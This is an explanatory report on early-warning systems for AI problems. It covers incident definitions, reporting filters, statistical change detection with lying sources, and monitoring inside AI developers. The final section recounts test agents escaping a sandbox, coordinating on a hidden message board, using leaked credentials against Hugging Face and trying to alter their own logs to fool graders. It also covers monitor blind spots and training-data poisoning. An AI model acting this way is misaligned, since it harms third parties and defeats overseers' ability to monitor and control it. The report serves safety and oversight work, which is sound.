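# Early-Warning Systems for AI Problems and the Reliability of the Information They Depend On

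## What an AI early-warning system must detect, and the steps a warning passes through

An early-warning system consists of the people, tools and rules that turn the first signs of a problem into a decision to act before the harm grows. Public health agencies run such systems for epidemics, and international air-safety rules require investigators to examine near misses as well as crashes. The equivalent for artificial intelligence (AI) is young, and no central body runs it. It includes monitoring software inside the companies that train AI models, independent researchers who probe the products, laws that require companies to report certain events, and public databases compiled largely from news reports. Signs of a single problem can appear at a developer, a cloud provider, a partner company or the maker of an app built on the model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open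 Problems in AI Incident Governance* that none of these actors can see all the signs.

### Incidents, misuse and capability jumps

Most official work on the subject starts from a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, whether directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The harm must be injury or damage to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

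In an unusual incident in 2026, an AI coding agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line) proposed a change to a piece of software, and the volunteer who maintained the software rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and attacked them in public. Damage to a person's reputation falls under the OECD's third group of harms. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used this case and nine others to test whether a set of escalation rules would detect real events.

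Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. GTG-1002, a Chinese-linked, state-sponsored group, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The OECD definition counts intentional misuse as a form of "use", so misuse that causes harm is also an incident. Misuse still needs separate monitoring because, unlike a malfunction, it involves a person with a reason to hide it.

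A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is larger or faster than earlier trends suggested. Suppose three successive models from one company complete 10, 14 and 19 per cent of a fixed set of hacking exercises, and the next completes 70 per cent. Nobody has been harmed, but defenders who had planned for about 25 per cent now have less time to prepare than they thought, and only the people who ran the exercises know it.

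The OECD uses a second term, "AI hazard", for an event, circumstance or series of events that has not yet hurt anyone but "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, which could have become incidents but did not, and risks in how a system is designed, trained or operated. A capability jump would count as a hazard, if it fits the OECD's scheme at all. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the definitions of both incident and hazard in a proposed reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

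Gomez and colleagues give a good example of a near miss. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in to services. The harm that followed was modest, but an attacker could have done much more with the same tokens.

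Whether such events belong in an incident record is disputed. The AI Incident Database, a public archive to which anyone can submit cases, accepts "near harm"; the OECD classifies it separately as a hazard; and most laws leave it out, as a later section describes. The wider definition is attractive for early warning because a report of a near miss can reach the people in charge before anyone is hurt, but it also gives them more reports to read. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

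Three more terms recur throughout this report. A signal is an observation that is more likely if a given problem exists than if it does not. For example, a burst of night-time requests from a new account is a signal of misuse, even though most such bursts come from students working to deadlines. A channel is the route by which a signal reaches someone who can act on it, such as an internal alert, a legal report or a news story. Attribution means establishing that AI caused an event, and whose system it was. Investigators can establish one without the other. Everyone agreed that an AI agent had attacked the software maintainer, but nobody identified its operator or underlying model. When Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even AI's involvement was unconfirmed.

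### Six filters between an event and the public record

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from public databases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes an event's path into these databases as a funnel with six filters in sequence: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

An invented case shows what each step removes. A pharmacy chain in Portugal runs an AI assistant on its website. On 3 March, a software update introduces a fault, and the assistant starts telling some customers to take double the prescribed dose of a blood-pressure drug. Twenty people follow the advice.

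Detection requires that the harm be noticeable. Twelve of the twenty people feel a little tired and think no more of it, while eight feel faint and mention it to somebody. Attribution requires that someone recognise an AI failure. Five of the eight blame the heat, their age or the drug, and three connect their symptoms with the assistant. Recording requires that evidence be created and kept. The chain deletes chat transcripts after 14 days, so two of the three have no evidence, but the third person's daughter took a screenshot.

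Disclosure requires the record to reach someone who will report it. The daughter could accept an apology and a voucher, but she complains to the chain's head office and later tells a local newspaper, which prints the story on 10 April. Capture depends on how a database finds its material. The OECD's database takes its events from a news-aggregation service and retrieves only those tagged with AI-related concepts, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An article about a "virtual assistant" may not have such a tag, and then the story enters a public record only if a reader submits it to the AI Incident Database.

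The last filter is scope, which requires the report to fit the database's definition. Fainting is harm to health, so this case counts as an incident. If the customer had spotted the error and followed the label on the box, the OECD would class the same fault as a hazard.

One entry now represents twenty people. Such losses multiply, so few events may be recorded even when no single filter is severe. If each of six filters lets through half of what reaches it, only about 1.6 per cent of events (½ to the sixth power) end up on record. The filters also favour some kinds of events over others. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States passes easily, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably never appears.

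The OECD monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. That figure can rise because AI does more harm per use, because exposure grows (more use in which harm could occur), or because reporting increases. The raw count does not distinguish between these causes.

### Where the time goes

The filters determine whether a public record exists. An early-warning system also has to be quick, and in the pharmacy case the newspaper story came a week after the chain had switched the assistant off. The database entry came too late to help these customers, though it might help the next company. The customers' protection depended on a shorter route, whose steps can be dated.

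| Moment | In the invented case | Who controls the wait before it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the problem begins | 3 March: the faulty update | – |
| First observation: someone sees a sign | 9 March: a customer phones her branch about dizziness | Whoever holds the logs or meets the victims: developer, deploying company, doctors, users |
| Recognition: someone understands the sign | 20 March: her daughter compares the chat with the prescription | Whoever interprets the sign: safety staff, doctors, families |
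| Report: word reaches someone able to act | 24 March: the complaint arrives at head office | The person who understood it, and often that person's employer |
| Verification: the recipient confirms it | 2 April: the assistant's supplier reproduces the fault | The recipient, who usually needs the developer's data |
| Decision: someone acts, or declines to | 3 April: the chain switches the assistant off | Whoever has the power to intervene: developer, deploying company, regulator |

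Detection delay is the time from the start of a problem until someone able to act recognises it. If the developer's own staff are the first to understand a sign, the delay ends then. In this case, a customer's daughter understood it first, but she could not switch anything off, so the delay continued through reporting and verification until 2 April, a total of 30 days. The decision took one more day. The longest waits were the 11 days before anyone understood the dizziness and the 9 days of checking, though nobody had concealed anything.

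Automated monitors allow faults to be noticed sooner, but only the kinds of faults they are designed to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. When many users are each harmed slightly, the developer and the company running the system may both miss the problem, and detection then depends entirely on the people affected.

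Gomez and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call detection asymmetry. A developer can see its model helping someone with a weapon, but any injury happens elsewhere. Police, doctors and families see the injury but don't know about the conversation. The developer therefore has the data but cannot tell how much harm followed, and it also has the least institutional reason to report. Gomez and colleagues use this to argue for compulsory reporting. The argument is strong, but compulsion affects only the report step. It doesn't help when nobody has understood a sign, and it adds work for whoever verifies the reports.

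Who controls the report step depends on the channel. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting, where regulations require organisations to report certain events; voluntary reporting, where individuals and groups choose whether to report; and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. A warning can fail at this step even if the earlier steps succeeded. One of the ten cases in Gomez and colleagues is an allegation that OpenAI's internal systems flagged a user's violent conversations, that the company did not alert the authorities, and that the user later carried out a school shooting.

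Epidemiologists already time the steps from an outbreak's emergence to the response. Under the 7-1-7 target, health services should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day, and complete their early response within seven more days. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* applied this target at a border crossing in Uganda. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a review of five countries, found medians of 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for early response. Only a minority of events met all three targets.

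*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Health services met the target for detection in 85 per cent of events, for notification in 73 per cent and for response in 83 per cent, but they met all three in only 50 per cent. That is close to the 52 per cent expected if the steps failed independently (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83). For dangerous communicable diseases, notification was on time in 95 per cent of events and response in 99 per cent, but detection was on time in only 71 per cent, so a good record on the later steps does not imply a good record on detection.

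AI incident reports do not yet allow this kind of analysis. The European Commission's template for serious incidents has separate fields for the start date and the date of detection, though Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission has not formally defined either. A regulator could work out the total delay from those two dates, but could not tell whether the time was spent noticing the fault or understanding it.

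Some problems have no start date. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who, on OpenAI's figures, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. They call this a standing condition, meaning harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no single event to report. They propose setting a normal level and raising the alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of harm departs from it. Epidemiologists do much the same with diseases that are always present, dating an outbreak from the day cases exceed the baseline by a predetermined amount. For AI, developers hold most of the data needed to calculate a baseline.

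### Missing, noisy and manipulated information

Three faults in the information can delay a warning at any of these steps. The information may be missing, because nobody reports it or the evidence no longer exists. It may be noisy, with true signals hard to pick out from irrelevant ones. Or someone may have manipulated it to shape what others see.

Missing information is easy to mistake for good news. An incident log may be empty because the system is safe or because nobody is looking for problems. In the pharmacy case, the chain had no record of 19 of the 20 people who followed the advice, and a manager reading the complaints file on 23 March would have found nothing wrong.

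The idea of signals lost in noise owes much to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she asked why Japan's 1941 attack surprised the United States, which could read secret Japanese codes. She found that the evidence was scattered across government agencies. Signals pointing to other targets obscured some of it, bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept the rest from being shared. The danger looks clear in hindsight because we now know which signals mattered.

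Outbreaks can be a tiny share of the alerts that a disease surveillance system receives. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that South Sudan's system received 414,057 alerts after August 2023. Staff verified 7 per cent of them and confirmed nine as outbreaks, which is about one outbreak for every 46,000 alerts. The other alerts were not all mistakes, since in earlier years the system had also taken in reports of pollution and fatal accidents, but someone still had to sort them. Rules that produce more reports can supply missing information, but they can also add to the noise.

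Manipulation differs from both because an opponent can adapt to whatever the watchers do. The Pravda network, which Gomez and colleagues link to Russian military intelligence, used more than 280 websites to plant Kremlin-aligned falsehoods where AI developers would collect them as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 per cent of the time. Anyone who checked a suspicious report against several of those sites and then a chatbot would seem to have found independent corroboration, but would in fact have consulted one source several times. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and independent auditors uncovered the operation. Gomez and colleagues judge that the developers would have missed it even if they had pooled all their data.

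## How missing, noisy and manipulated reports lengthen detection: the mathematics

Statisticians have long had ways to estimate how much bad information delays detection. Many of these methods came from factory quality control and apply to AI incidents with few changes.

### How much a single flag proves

Suppose a developer runs an automated monitor over transcripts of users' conversations with its model, and one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor flags 95 per cent of the dangerous transcripts and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million transcripts, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flagged transcript in 106 is dangerous.

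This is Bayes' rule applied to counts, but the rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a transcript is dangerous after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and the flag multiplies them by 95. The flag is strong evidence, but dangerous transcripts are so rare that a flagged one still has less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

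Ignoring the base rate is a common mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that software for detecting computer intrusions needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that it is still unclear how low the false-alarm rate has to be. In the transcript example, only one flag in 101 would be real even with a perfect detection rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about half the flags real.

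The share of correct alerts in a published test of an AI monitor therefore depends heavily on how common the problem was in that test. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for rogue AI agents. The best, a language model, caught 95.4 per cent of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the rest. Since 8.1 per cent of the test cases were rogue, about 60 per cent of its alerts were correct. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, about one in 590 of its alerts would be correct. A pattern-matching monitor in the same test caught 86 per cent of rogue cases but also flagged 78 per cent of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an alert raises the odds that a case is rogue by only about 10 per cent.

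A monitor that catches fewer problems can still be more useful. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models spot faulty citations. If 2 per cent of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer of the faulty citations but raised far fewer false alarms, so its flags would be right more than twice as often.

Whether a flag that is right once in 106 deserves a response depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Call the probability that the problem is real p, the cost of acting on a false alarm C_false and the cost of missing a real problem C_miss. Ignoring the flag loses p × C_miss on average, and acting on it loses (1 − p) × C_false. Acting is the better choice when

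p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The flag in the example, at 0.94 per cent, is just below it.

Each possible response has its own threshold. If a wasted reading of a transcript costs a thousandth of a miss, the threshold is 0.1 per cent and staff should read every flagged transcript. If wrongly suspending a user costs a tenth of a miss, the threshold is 9 per cent, and one flag is nowhere near enough. A second monitor, equally good and with mistakes unrelated to the first's, would raise the probability to 47 per cent by flagging the same transcript. (A later section considers when authorities should act on reports that nobody has verified.)

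Noise delays detection partly because reviewers need time to read every flag. Suppose a million transcripts come in each day and reviewers can read 5,000 flagged ones. The monitor produces about 10,100 flags a day, so the backlog grows by about 5,100 a day. After 30 days, a newly flagged transcript waits behind roughly 153,000 others, which would take the reviewers about a month to read.

### Detecting a rise in the number of reports

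Many problems show up only as a change in a rate. One complaint about a chatbot's medical advice may be a fluke, but 15 complaints a month where there used to be 10 may mean something has gone wrong. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with such changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes its aim as raising an alarm as soon as possible after the data change, while limiting false alarms.

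Suppose a regulator normally receives an average of 10 reports a month, and a fault raises that average to 15. Monthly counts vary by chance, and this variation is usually modeled with the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events arriving at a steady average rate. With an average of 10, a month with 15 or more reports occurs by chance about once a year, so the regulator can't simply set its alarm threshold at 15.

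E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It works as follows:

1. Give each month a score: the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that month's count is under the raised rate than under the normal one. For a rise from 10 to 15, the score is 0.4055 × count − 5, which is positive for 13 or more reports and negative for 12 or fewer.
2. Add the score to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, set it to zero.
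3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Without the reset, years of quiet months would build up a large negative total, which a real rise would have to cancel before anyone noticed. In the invented series below, the fault begins in May and the threshold is 4.79.

| Month | Reports | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | −0.54 | 0 |
| February | 12 | −0.13 | 0 |
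| March | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| April | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| May | 16 | +1.49 | 1.49 |
| June | 13 | +0.27 | 1.76 |
| July | 17 | +1.89 | 3.65 |
| August | 16 | +1.49 | 5.14: alarm |

A rule that checked each month separately would need an alarm threshold of 19 to keep false alarms more than ten years apart on average. No month here reaches that count, so the rule would not have raised an alarm. On average, it would take about five and a half months to detect a rise of this size.

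Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated shift that begins at observation 500 and is too small to see by eye. With the threshold at 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations after it begins. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out the best that any such rule can do. His approximation for the average delay, in the worst case, is

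delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

where γ is the mean time between false alarms and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average score per period once the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives a simple way to understand it. Each new observation adds D units of evidence on average, and a limit of one false alarm per γ periods means collecting ln(γ) units before stopping. CUSUM reaches this limit when γ is large, and Xie and colleagues note that later work proved a slightly modified version exactly optimal.

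For Poisson counts that rise from an average of λ₀ to λ₁, D = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). If the average rises from 10 to 15, D is 15 × 0.4055 − 5, or about 1.08. If the regulator tolerates one false alarm in ten years, γ is 120 months, ln(γ) is 4.79, and the delay, ln(γ)/D, is about 4.4 months.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of γ, a much stricter limit on false alarms adds fairly little delay when the data are good. Allowing one false alarm a century instead of one a decade adds only about two months. Richer data make a much larger difference to the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the same formula to detecting when a language model's answer starts to go wrong. With signals worth about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of a word) and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. A regulator counting monthly reports gets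 less than a third as much evidence from a whole month as the detector gets from one token.

### The price of each fault

The same formula shows how faulty reports affect detection delay. It is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate only as γ grows very large. Because γ is only 120 months here, the delays are approximate and probably too long. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) gives exact expressions for a signal that varies continuously rather than in monthly counts. As a check, the last column shows the results of those expressions for the same γ and D.

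| Situation | Average monthly reports, before and after | D | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the continuous-signal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every event reaches the regulator | 10 → 15 | 1.08 | 4.4 months | 3.6 months |
| One event in five reaches the regulator | 2 → 3 | 0.216 | 22 months | 11 months |
| 20 irrelevant reports also arrive each month | 30 → 35 | 0.395 | 12 months | 7.5 months |
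| Someone suppresses three of the five extra reports | 10 → 12 | 0.188 | 25 months | 12 months |

The two methods disagree by a factor of about two in the slow cases, but they put the four situations in the same order.

Under-reporting reduces D proportionally. If only a fifth of events are reported, each month provides a fifth as much evidence, and Lorden's formula gives a delay five times as long. Extending the time between false alarms to a century, which adds about two months to the delay with full reporting, then adds nearly eleven.

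With noise, all five extra reports still arrive, but the 20 irrelevant reports make the monthly total vary more, so the increase is harder to detect. The 12-month figure also depends on the irrelevant reports arriving at a steady, known rate. If their number jumped for a reason unrelated to the problem, the regulator would have a false alarm that the calculation does not allow for.

Suppression lengthens detection the most here, although it removes the fewest reports. Under-reporting removes 12 of the 15 monthly reports and suppression removes only three, but all three come from the rise. For modest changes, D grows roughly with the square of the rise, so cutting the rise from five reports to two removes more than four-fifths of the evidence.

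The 25-month figure assumes that the regulator knew to look for a rise to 12; otherwise, detection could take longer. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 15 gives a month with 12 reports a slightly negative score, so its total keeps drifting back to zero and it raises the alarm only by chance. Lorden also studied a version that does not require the new rate to be known in advance. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, this version's delay follows the same formula when γ is large. But it can only recover the evidence that the suppressor has left. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies the harder case in which the change shrinks towards zero as fewer false alarms are allowed.

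### A rise that leaves the count flat

In all four situations, the share of events that people report stays constant. If that share changes, the count can become useless. Suppose 50 events happen each month and 20 per cent of them reach the regulator, which makes 10 reports. Events then rise by half, to 75. Over the same period a newspaper stops covering them and the share reported falls to 13.3 per cent, so the regulator still receives 10 reports a month.

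If the events follow a Poisson distribution and each has the same chance of reaching the regulator, the reports follow one too. The counts therefore have the same distribution before and after the rise, so D is zero and the expected delay has no limit. No test on the counts alone can tell the two periods apart.

A rise in reporting can just as easily be mistaken for a rise in harm. If events stay at 50 a month and the share reported rises from 20 to 30 per cent, perhaps because a new hotline opens, reports go from 10 to 15 a month. CUSUM would detect this increase in about four months. The limit of one false alarm in ten years does not prevent this error, because it covers only alarms caused by chance.

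Raw counts in public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to adjust these counts for exposure, media attention and late reporting, as a later section describes.

The regulator needs a second kind of data, such as the share of events that go unreported. It could find 200 incidents by other means, perhaps by sampling transcripts, and check how many had also been reported. It would expect about 40 before the change and 27 after it. That difference is less than two standard errors, so a single audit of this size would be only weak evidence that reporting had fallen.

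### Ten stories from one source

A warning often gains credibility because several outlets carry it. How much it should gain depends on whether they could all be making the same mistake. If n sources are equally reliable and every pair of them has errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Ten news stories with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. The formula also has a ceiling of 1/ρ, so at that correlation a thousand stories would still be worth no more than 1.25.

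Independence here depends on whether reporters' errors are correlated. Two reporters can agree and still be independent if each saw the event for themselves, but not if they agree because both copied the same press release, since both would repeat its errors.

Counting copies as separate sources can turn a weak case into an apparently overwhelming one. Suppose a rumour starts with a 1 per cent chance of being true, and one independent story makes it three times as likely in terms of odds. Ten independent stories would multiply the odds by three ten times over and bring the probability to 99.8 per cent. With 1.2 effective stories, the probability is only about 4 per cent. (Using the effective number in this way is exact only for certain kinds of error, such as those that follow a bell curve, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.)

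Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this idea to AI judges. He had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not have raised the total above about 2.6.

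When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if they had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An organisation that has several AI models check an incident report could easily trust their agreement too much.

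*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula translates directly into the precision of the average error only when the judges' errors have equal variance. The formula also treats errors as accidental, so it doesn't account for a source that lies.

### Sources that lie

Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it may fail in any way, including by sending whatever an opponent wants. Bayraktar and Lai studied change detection when one sensor in a network is Byzantine. A sensor can be any source of evidence, such as one of seven incident-reporting channels that feed one office.

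Pooling the evidence from all seven channels into a single CUSUM is the best method if they all report honestly. But if even one channel reports invented incidents every month, the total rises steadily when nothing has happened. To keep false alarms ten years apart, the office would have to set the threshold higher than ten years of invented incidents could push the total, and a real rise would then take years to trigger an alarm. Bayraktar and Lai prove that the delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm.

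Their solution is to run a separate CUSUM on each channel and have the office act only when a second channel raises an alarm. One dishonest channel can't trigger a false alarm alone, and it can't prevent a real one by staying silent if two honest channels detect the rise. The delay again grows only with the logarithm of γ.

Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, extend this to any number of liars up to a known maximum, M. They assume an opponent who controls all the liars together, sees the honest channels' data and knows when the change happens. Before the change, the liars' most damaging strategy is to raise alarms constantly, so the office must wait for alarms from at least M + 1 channels. After the change, their most damaging strategy is to stay silent, so the office can't require more alarms than there are honest channels that notice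 the change. A workable rule therefore exists only if more than M honest channels notice it.

Waiting for M + 1 alarms is safe, but it can be slow. For large γ, its delay is the same as for one honest channel working alone, however many others there are. Fellouris and colleagues propose a faster rule, Low-Sum-CUSUM, in which the office takes every channel's running total, discards the M highest and adds up the rest. If the liars inflate their totals, they cannot push the sum above what the honest channels alone would produce. If they stay at zero, the office discards M honest totals instead. The delay is then

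ln(γ) / ((B − M) × D)

where B is the number of honest channels that notice the change and D is the evidence that each provides per month.

Suppose each of the seven channels receives reports at the thin rate in the table above, rising from two a month to three. Lorden's formula gives a delay of 22 months for one channel alone and about 3 months for all seven if they are honest and the office pools their evidence. If two channels are dishonest and the other five all detect the rise, waiting for the third alarm takes about 22 months and Low-Sum-CUSUM takes about 7. If one of the five honest channels misses the rise, Low-Sum-CUSUM takes about 11 months. With three dishonest channels and four honest ones, it takes about 22 months, and with four dishonest channels no rule is safe. These figures are as approximate as the earlier ones.

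Fellouris and colleagues prove that when honest channels outnumber lying ones by exactly one, waiting for M + 1 alarms performs better than Low-Sum-CUSUM at any given false-alarm rate. In their simulations, this simpler rule performed better with two lying sensors and three honest ones, but worse with one lying sensor and five honest ones.

They conjectured that no rule could improve on the B − M formula when γ is large, and Huang, Huang and Lin (2019) proved it in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*. In their proof, the liars send abnormal data before the change and normal data after it, so each liar effectively cancels one honest sensor. Huang and colleagues also show that, for large γ, sensors can achieve the best possible delay by sending only a yes or a no at each moment. That would suit AI developers who are willing to report a rise but not to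 hand over the conversations behind it.

All of this assumes that the honest channels are independent and that the office knows the maximum number of liars. An opponent can attack both assumptions by creating sources. If the office recognises that the roughly 280 websites of the Pravda network have one operator, it can count them as one liar, which two honest channels can outvote. If it counts each website separately, it needs more than 280 honest channels to outvote them.

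## Monitoring inside AI developers: alerts that were seen, missed or explained away

The channels in those calculations all depend on somebody reporting an event. A developer's own monitoring can start earlier, because the company's computers record what its models do as it happens. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies' records had contained signs of trouble for weeks or months.

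### What a developer records, and who can act on it

An agent leaves two main kinds of record. Its transcript contains the instructions it received, its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before acting), each command it issued and each result. The machines it runs on also record network connections, logins and the use of access keys. Security software scans these machine logs for patterns such as one computer probing many others. People can't read transcripts in bulk, so developers use other language models to read them and flag deception, cheating or attempts to get around restrictions.

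Some of these monitors work live, checking each action before the computer carries it out and blocking it if necessary. This can prevent harm, but the check has to rely on an incomplete transcript. Others work offline on finished transcripts, often only a sample of them, so they can use the full record of what happened, but the harm may already be done.

An alert goes to whoever is on call, who can dismiss it, investigate it or recommend stopping the run. Technology companies have long used on-call rotas for outages and intruders, but these are poorly suited to misbehaving agents. OpenAI's technical report on the case below notes that such behaviour doesn't always fall clearly under either safety or security and can need specialists from several teams. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond,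 and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

Monitoring coverage was weak in developers' tests of how dangerous their models are. To measure the limit of a model's hacking ability, a developer has to switch off the filters that stop customers from using it to hack. Even if left on, those filters would be of little use as alarms. When Anthropic ran its cyber filters over transcripts of three intrusions by its own models, they all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A filter that triggers at the start of every hacking test has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is about equally likely to trigger whether or not the agent has left the exercise and begun attacking a third party.

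A company can stop blocking a model and still monitor it. Before July 2026, OpenAI ran monitors on the chain of thought in many of its main training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but not in the tests that went wrong. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

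### The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion, signal by signal

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

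| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board; forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | Apparently not escalated |
| 27 June | Security alert: probing of the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced correctly, but misjudged |
| 4–5 July | Server outage and a second alert | OpenAI's incident responders | Partly misread |
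| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet, then Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Absent: no monitor raised it |
| 11–13 July | Signs of an intruder in Hugging Face's logs | Hugging Face | Detected and contained |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI | Not connected with its own tests |
| 19 July | Security alert: unusual use of access rights | OpenAI's incident responders | Acted on |

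The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed and left a note on an internal server asking whether any other agent had a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents also reached the internet from tasks that OpenAI had meant to seal off. A team noticed both behaviours at about that time, but OpenAI has not explained what the team did next. The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board or of its importance, so the team's observation probably never reached them. Models cheat so often in training that OpenAI calls fighting it "a constant effort", and researchers who see cheating every week may not think to call the security department.

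The alert of 27 June reached the right people. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons. The staff may have thought that a hacking test should produce network probing. They also did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, which nobody discovered until 5 July. Even so, a needless pause does so much less harm than a missed intrusion that even a small chance of a real problem would have justified pausing the test.

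Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server made it crash. Responders investigated the next day, found the unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They blocked the flaw that the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. By the usual standards of computer security, this was a competent response to a break-in. But the responders had fixed one flaw and left in place the agents that had gone looking for it. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. (The repair had wiped the old one, although OpenAI kept a copy of the server's storage.)

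OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, though there were strong signals in that period. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. One reasoned in its chain of thought that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal. A monitor looking for such phrases would have had plenty to flag.

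Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions so that the test's automatic scorer would not mark them as cheats. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and it found little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. The records were usable, but no chain-of-thought monitor was reading them.

### Two companies with halves of the evidence

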